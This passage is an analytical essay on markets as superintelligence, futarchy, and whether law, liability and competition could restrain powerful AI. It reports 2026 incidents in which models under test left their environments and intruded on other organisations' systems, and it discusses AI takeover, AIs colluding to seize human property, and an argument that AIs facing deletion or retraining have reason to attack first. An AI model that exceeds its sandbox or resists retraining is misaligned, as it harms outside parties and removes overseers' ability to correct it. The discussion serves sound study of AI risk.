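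The critics are right about this, and it limits what the experiment can show about Hayek's idea. Every program started with its values or costs already filled in. If competition is how people find out what things are worth to them, as Hayek came to argue, then the programmers had done the hardest part before trading began. The experiment supports the view that market rules can do a great deal of computing with very little help, but it didn't test whether competition helps people discover those values.

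Smarter traders do not always make a market work better. In 1990, 30 trading programs competed in a tournament organised in Santa Fe. The winning program, by Todd Kaplan, let the others haggle and took the deal when a bid and an ask came close. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, when researchers later let successful programs multiply, Kaplan's came to dominate and the market became less efficient. Presumably, too few programs were left to do the haggling.

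### Prices that are hard to outguess

Buyers seldom know what a share is worth, because that depends on what the company will earn and what others will later pay. Its price is therefore partly a forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has long used share prices to illustrate how people should think about a mind much better than their own. He and Nate Soares restated the argument in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

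Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario. The people selling him the shares have heard of Super Mario too. If they had not, the first fund to learn of the game would have bought shares until the price reflected it. Economists call this the efficient market hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer "inexploitable prices hypothesis", because people take "efficient" to mean that markets are wise or fair.

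Yudkowsky's general term is epistemic efficiency. If v is the true value of something, p is an estimate of it and I is all the information you have, then the estimate is epistemically efficient relative to you when

E[v − p | I] = 0.

The error you should expect in a market price, averaged over everything that might be true given what you know, is zero. Suppose a drug company's shares cost $50. They will be worth $80 if a trial succeeds, which has a one in four chance, and $40 if it fails. The price is certain to be wrong, either $30 too low or $10 too high, but the average error is ¼ × 30 − ¾ × 10 = 0, so you cannot expect to gain by buying or by selling. Now suppose one trader learns that the chance of success is really one in two. To her the shares are worth $60 on average, so she buys at $50 and profits from what she knows. Her buying also puts that knowledge into the price, by pushing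 it up until there is nothing left to gain.

Yudkowsky thinks people should treat a superintelligence's estimates the same way. A superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. But if you can see a reason it would guess 10% too low, it can see that reason too and will already have corrected for it.

Market prices are imperfect. A price may be efficient relative to what one person knows but not relative to what a company insider knows. Yudkowsky and Soares mention friends who made good money by predicting, before other investors did, how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices. Traders also need a way to bet on what they know. Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it and aim to buy it back later for less. Nobody can do that with a particular house, so optimistic buyers in a town can keep house prices above the level that careful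 observers expect to last.

Costs can also keep a wrong price from being corrected. At one point during the 2016 US presidential race, one betting site put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60% and another put it at 80%. Betting on Clinton at the first site and Donald Trump at the second would have cost about 80 cents and paid a dollar whoever won. The gap remained because fees, taxes and an $850 limit on each bet took away most of the profit.

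A heavily traded price is more accurate than the judgment of nearly everyone who trades at it, and in that sense the market is smarter than the people in it. But the market is best at forecasting its own price a little later, which is a much narrower ability than judging a scientific theory or a war plan.

### Why share prices cannot design a reactor

Yudkowsky calls a system instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better way for it to reach its goals. A strong chess program has this property relative to an ordinary player. If its move looks like a blunder, the player should assume he has missed something.

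Yudkowsky argues that markets have no counterpart to this, because a price does not choose between strategies. His example is a nuclear reactor that runs on liquid thorium fuel. Nobody knows how to put $100 million into an asset market and get back a reactor design so good that anyone who claims to have a better one must be wrong. In market economies, engineers at particular firms design the reactors, and an outsider who thinks a firm has chosen badly is sometimes right.

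Companies make such mistakes even when their share prices are accurate. A company's shares often jump when it dismisses a chief executive whom investors have long considered a bad choice. Suppose a firm would be worth 100 under someone competent but is worth 90 under its present chief, whom the board is determined to keep. The correct price is then 90, which reflects the board's bad decision but does nothing to reverse it. An investor who sees the mistake cannot profit from it unless she can buy enough of the firm to replace the board.

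Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are not superintelligences, and he rejects the suggestion that they are the real threat and just as serious as superintelligence. They also fall outside Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence", which applies only to a group that performs far better than any existing one.

In the discussion that followed, one of Yudkowsky's critics doubted that the definition settles much. Few arguments about the danger of AI depend on a system being better than people at everything, he wrote, and the safety problem does not change in kind when one is. A system that is smarter than people in some ways is already a problem if it pursues the wrong things. He thought it reasonable to apply the idea of alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what people want, to organisations as well as AI, and he expected many solutions to work for both, though he agreed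 that the AI problem matters much more. Yudkowsky answered that efficiency was still a useful idea, partly because it gives a short reply to people who predict that a powerful AI will overlook something they can see.

The critic has the better argument about danger, since a chemical company can poison a river without being able to design the best possible reactor. Yudkowsky's distinction matters more for how people can respond. Regulators, rivals and journalists can find and exploit errors in a company's plans, but they could not count on finding any in the plans of an instrumentally efficient opponent.

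### Futarchy, or choosing policies by price

Robin Hanson has proposed a way to connect prices to decisions, which he calls futarchy. Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and prices in betting markets would determine which policies to adopt. Each proposal would have two markets, one for bets on future welfare if it passes and one for bets on future welfare if it fails. If the price was higher in the first market, the proposal would become law. The organisers would then cancel all bets in the market whose condition had not come true.

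Hanson wanted to start with companies. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded his plan for markets where investors would bet on what each Fortune 500 company's share price would be if its chief executive left, and what it would be if the chief executive stayed. He guessed that the markets would cost about $1 million to set up. Investors who knew that a company had the wrong chief executive could then tell the board through their trades, and make money doing so.

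The main difficulty is that a conditional price estimates what a firm will be worth if the board dismisses its chief executive, which may differ from the effect of the dismissal on the firm's value. Suppose there are 60 similar firms, each worth 110 if another company offers to buy it and 80 if not, and that dismissing the chief executive affects neither these values nor the chance of an offer. Directors often hear of a buyer early, and some dismiss the old management before the sale.

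| | Firms with a buyer (worth 110) | Firms without (worth 80) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief dismissed | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Chief kept | 10 | 20 | 90 |

Suppose that two thirds of firms that dismiss their chief executive find a buyer, compared with one third of those that do not, but that dismissal does not itself attract buyers. Traders who know only these proportions will pay 100 for a share on condition that the chief executive is dismissed and 90 on condition that the chief executive stays. Both prices are epistemically efficient relative to those traders. But a board that dismisses its chief executive because of the 10-point gap will gain nothing by it.

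*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection with an election example, in which whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. The market therefore links her victory to the attack, although she does not cause it. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses the example of whether Tesla should fire Elon Musk and concludes that futarchy does not work.

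Hanson accepts that this problem exists, and names it in his post *Decision Selection Bias*, but he considers it rare and fixable. It arises when the people who decide know something that the traders do not. If the directors could trade, they would push both conditional prices up to 110 if they knew of a buyer, or down to 80 if they knew there was none, and either would close the misleading gap. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he adds that boards should announce the time of a decision just beforehand, so that traders need not worry about what the directors might learn in the meantime. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that he has also argued for letting the market itself make the decision.

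That last remedy is weaker than it looks, because the market's decision can reveal information. Suppose a firm will build a lavish headquarters if traders approve, and they will approve only if orders look strong. Each trader has seen a few of the orders. When she values a share on condition that the firm builds, she has to assume that the others have seen good orders, because her bet is cancelled if the firm doesn't build. The share price conditional on building therefore reflects good news about orders that the new headquarters did not cause.

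Deciding at random removes the problem. If all 60 boards had tossed a coin, about half the firms in each group would have had a buyer, and both conditional prices would have been 95. Hanson has suggested a more limited version in which the system rejects, at random, perhaps 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. He thinks this would give sound estimates of what happens without a proposal, though the estimates of what happens with it could still be biased. It also means losing one good proposal in 20. And traders have little reason to study carefully what would happen after a random rejection, because their bets on it will usually be cancelled.

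Even a perfect futarchy would not give markets the skill that Yudkowsky says they lack. It could rank two reactor designs, but someone would have to create them first.

### Whether a market has goals

A chess program's goal is to win, but it is less clear what a market's goal is, or whether it makes sense to ask. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, discussed this question with Soares after a public debate with Yudkowsky. Many arguments about AI assume that a system nobody can exploit must behave as if it were pursuing a single set of goals, and Wentworth offered markets as a counterexample.

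Wentworth concluded that a market can be impossible to exploit without having a single set of preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only members of a market that holds 30 peppers and 30 mushrooms. Alice prefers peppers and would give up nearly two mushrooms for one more. Bob prefers mushrooms and would give up nearly two peppers for one more. An outsider offers to give the market one pepper in exchange for one mushroom. If Alice owns almost everything, the market accepts. If Bob does, it refuses, but would accept the reverse trade. The total stock is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine which trade the market will accept. The outsider still can't use a series of trades to leave the members with less of everything in either case, because each member refuses any trade that makes them worse off.

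Soares replied that Wentworth was looking for preferences over the wrong things. A market may rank outcomes by which people get which goods, rather than by the total numbers of peppers and mushrooms, and it can then consistently value a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob.

Wentworth answered this too, with an example in which someone offers the market two deals. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, so the market turns down both. Together the deals would have given Alice two more peppers and left Bob with as many mushrooms as before, and something with a consistent set of goals would not refuse that gain. Soares said that sensible people would accept both deals and Alice would then give Bob one of her two extra peppers. Wentworth pointed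 out that this requires a private arrangement outside the market price. Soares agreed, but thought that people who wanted the peppers would find a way to make one.

Soares eventually granted that many existing systems are worse at picking up free gains than at avoiding exploitation, and Wentworth granted that clever enough traders might do both. Wentworth's description fits today's markets better. The hospital workshop that could not afford any tin had no influence on its price. If the workshop had received a larger grant, the price would have been different and the tin would have gone to different places, even with the same mines, the same manufacturers and the same opinions about what tin is for.

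## Whether law and competition could restrain AI

Robin Hanson thinks that people who live alongside very capable AI should care most about whether it obeys the law, and much less about its values. In 2009 he compared the problem to choosing a foreign country to retire in. A sensible retiree looks for low prices, agreeable neighbours and safety from thieves. She does not survey the inhabitants' values or choose a country because its people are weak and stupid. She has little work to offer, but her savings will support her as long as the locals respect property. Hanson expected humans to be in the same position once machines far surpassed them, living comfortably but without a central role in the world.

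### From firms to machines

He gave a fuller version of the argument in a 2023 essay for the magazine Quillette, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* With the 2009 comparison added, it has four premises:

1. Organisations that can do far more than any individual already exist.
2. Law, liability, trade and competition keep them tolerable, although they do not share everyone's values.
3. AI will improve gradually, and many competing organisations will supply it and watch it closely.
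4. The same rules will go on protecting people's property when AIs are much more capable than people.

If all four hold, people can restrain AI as they already restrain firms. Hanson calls companies, non-profits and government bodies "superintelligent", but not the market economy. The market helps discipline them, since a firm whose AI misbehaves may lose customers to rivals and have to pay damages.

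His evidence that shared values matter little comes from history. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a 2010 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, he argued that our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew. Trade, contracts, law and treaties have since let people live peacefully with strangers, who only need to understand what others expect of them and speak a language that somebody can translate.

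Some people go further than Hanson and argue that markets are themselves superintelligent, because people who trade produce far more than they could without trading. Markets also grow exponentially, nobody fully understands how they make even a pencil, and pollution and monopoly show how hard they are to steer. People fear AI for these same properties, yet humanity has lived with markets for centuries.

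This shows that the four properties together need not be fatal. But a market's abilities depend on who trades in it. In one reply's example, 15 house cats pass goods to one another through a chute, but they would never learn abstract mathematics however well they traded. If markets are only mildly superhuman, as this suggests, surviving them is little evidence that we would survive something much more capable. Unlike markets, AI might also keep working without people.

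Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence began thousands of years ago, long before the industrial revolution, to which Shalizi dated the Singularity. In a November 2025 talk, which the Harvard Gazette reported in *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples. He still thinks AI becomes dangerous when engineers separate it from people, because it then lacks the feedback that keeps a system stable. Weyl agrees with Hanson that superhuman systems already exist, but he thinks they work because people take part in them, whereas Hanson's retirees take almost no part.

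### One winner or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), about whether AI would arrive gradually. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. It keeps the improvements secret and uses each round to speed up the next, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In Hanson's view, this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small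 ones come from a large community of builders and users.

He also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead tends to be large when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win makes the next easier. It tends to be small when firms buy from one another, share standards or can copy each other's work. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", how quickly a competitor can use its output to produce more. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not.

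Hanson later compared the idea of one small team outgrowing the world economy within days or months to "a super-villain comic book plot". *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's 15 reasons for this view. He argued, for example, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, that the overall design of AI systems had made only a modest difference in 60 years, and that better hardware seemed to drive progress in algorithms.

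Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it.

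This is recursivity in a real company, and the finding about computing power counts against Hanson's view of hardware. But twice the pace is far too slow to outgrow the world economy in months. Anthropic also sells its tools, which UberTool mostly would not do, and OpenAI and Google sell models of similar ability.

The effect on competition depends on whether the speed-up spreads. Suppose two developers start level and one works s times as fast as the other. After a year its lead, measured in months of the slower developer's work, is

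12(s − 1).

That is about five weeks if s is 1.1, a year if s is 2 and almost two years if s is 2.9. If rivals speed up equally, there is no lead. Hanson expected leaking information to keep competitors close together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to avoid accelerating other developers. So the company evidently agrees with Hanson that rivals could catch up by learning its methods, and is trying to prevent it, as UberTool would.

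### Who watches, and who pays

Hanson wrote in Quillette that organisations usually test and monitor their AIs in great detail, because doing so is cheap and because failures can embarrass them and make them liable for damage. He expected AI suppliers and their customers to bear most of the losses from any failure, as a firm's owners do when a manager steals from them.

In 2026 some failures affected outsiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that several models under test had escaped a closed environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and reported, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The first review had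 missed it, and staff came across it only in August. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

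Monitoring does seem to take little effort. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts within weeks and found no other case as serious. But the company had missed the January case for seven months, and began looking only after a rival's announcement. Hanson also relies on developers to test AIs in unusual situations, but here the tests themselves led to the intrusions.

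A company may also underestimate its own risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For failures that hurt outsiders, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. That could work well for incidents of this size, but it works badly when the possible damage exceeds the company's worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can save $5 billion by skipping a precaution, but doing so creates a 1% chance of an accident that causes $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and it profits by taking the risk. Insurance would change this only if the insurer could pay $10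 trillion.

The economist James Miller, who usually favours free markets, thinks that competition makes the problem worse. Neighbours can bargain with the owner of a noisy bakery, and a city can regulate smoke, but the danger from AI would fall on the whole world, perhaps years later, and experts disagree about whether it exists. A developer that slows down loses ground to its rivals, and an employee who resigns on principle can be replaced. Miller argues that developers might therefore continue even if they all saw that they were heading for extinction and would gladly give up some wealth to reduce the risk. He suggests letting AI companies collude to slow down, though he admits that this might make them too powerful.

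Hanson's essay does not directly address this race. It recommends waiting until people understand the problems better, arguing that AIs were not yet powerful enough to cause harm. That claim was more plausible in 2023 than after the incidents of 2026.

### When it pays to respect property

The researcher Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from much more powerful machines, but she partly changed her mind after considering when machines would benefit from stealing. A single AI facing a single person might steal whenever it would gain more from using the property than it would lose by stealing it. But among many AIs, law works as a promise by everyone to side with the victim. A would-be thief has to recruit a majority without anyone reporting the plan, and those who join have to worry that they will be in the minority next time.

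A simple example shows how much this fear could do. Suppose 100 AIs own one unit of wealth each and could seize everything people own, which would give each AI a gain of g. The seizure sets a precedent, and each AI then has a probability q of losing everything in a later one. Joining in pays only if

(1 − q)(1 + g) > 1.

If people together own one unit, g is 0.01, and a 1% risk is enough to deter the AIs. If people own 100 units, g is 1, and the risk would have to reach 50%. On these assumptions, people are safest when they own very little, as in Hanson's retirement scenario, and in most danger while they still own most of the world's wealth.

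The risk q also depends on who the victims are. If the AIs see taking human property as a special case that threatens none of them, q may be close to zero. Grace therefore warned against separate laws for people and machines, and thought people would be safer among many kinds of machine and human-machine mixtures, with no obvious dividing line. Hanson also wants the same institutions for both. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposed strict enforcement of contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. Later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling all contract law. He conceded that this might not work in every case.

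Law could not restrain an AI, or a united group of AIs, more powerful than everyone else combined, so Hanson's case for law depends on his argument that AI progress will be gradual. Grace also acknowledges that compassion may help protect weak people now. Hanson replies that economists attribute this protection much more to legal punishment and social disapproval than to altruism.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that present law makes conflict between humans and AI more likely. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* models the situation as a game. An AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that its goals differ from their own may delete or retrain it. An AI that can plan will expect this and has a reason to attack first. The threat of punishment would not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

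| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to both sides, then after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

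This makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 and not 0. If future trade is worth V to each side, and each believes the other will trade with probability p, then trading is the better choice only if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

With 2,000 exchanges, V is 6,000, so p has to be above one half. Salib and Goldstein leave patience out of their model and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, and attacking yields more.

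Salib and Goldstein apply their argument only to AIs of moderate power, and for the long run they assume that human work keeps some value. Human work might keep some value even if AIs were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. This reasoning fails if human workers use up a resource the AIs are short of. People need energy to live, so an AI that is short of energy may prefer to do its own repairs rather than pay people to do them. Hanson himself pointed out that when cars arrived, most horses' work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them alive.

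### An economy that no longer needs people

People could lose out even if no AI broke the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies serve people largely because they depend on people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most people can pay for what they buy because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, many more people will be unable to pay for what they need.

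Competition speeds this up, because a company that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that lets AI decide. A state funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. In the milder outcome, people live well, but more and more of the economy serves purposes other than theirs. In the worse one, AIs outbid people for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. But progress would only have to continue until machines could do most paid work more cheaply than people.

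In Quillette, Hanson suggests that people buy insurance against AI suddenly taking most jobs, with payouts from a worldwide portfolio of assets such as computer hardware, energy and land. He accepts that AIs might come to run civilisation, and seems untroubled by this if they earn their position under the rules that people now apply to each other. Some critics fear that AI managers would keep more for themselves as they became harder for their owners to understand. Hanson answers that research on such self-dealing does not support the idea that it grows with the gap in intelligence between managers and owners. This is weak reassurance, since that research is mostly about people managing for other people, where the gap is small.

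Insurance could replace lost wages, but only if courts kept enforcing the policies. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to turn into influence over law, so people who own a shrinking share of the economy would have less say in the rules that protect their savings. Hanson's retiree is safe because the locals need property law for themselves, but they could keep that law and still change foreigners' rights under it.

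In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) want to keep people economically useful by making AI as decentralised as a market. They call markets the best example of a human system that is already narrowly superintelligent and, like Hayek, attribute this to dispersed knowledge. They argue that a central AI planner would need cameras on every corner and microphones on every person, and that whoever captured it could rule as a dictator. Instead, they propose training models for individuals on each person's own knowledge, including tacit knowledge.

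Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's cafe model shows the risk in this. Once software holds what a manager knows, a headquarters can own that knowledge, so the plan depends on people keeping control of their AI models and continuing to know things that other AIs could not learn more cheaply. Drago and Laine concede that an AI could take over the world without being able to run an economy well, just as many governments rule countries they mismanage. If Hayek is right, such a ruler would probably waste a great deal, but that is no reason to think the takeover would fail.
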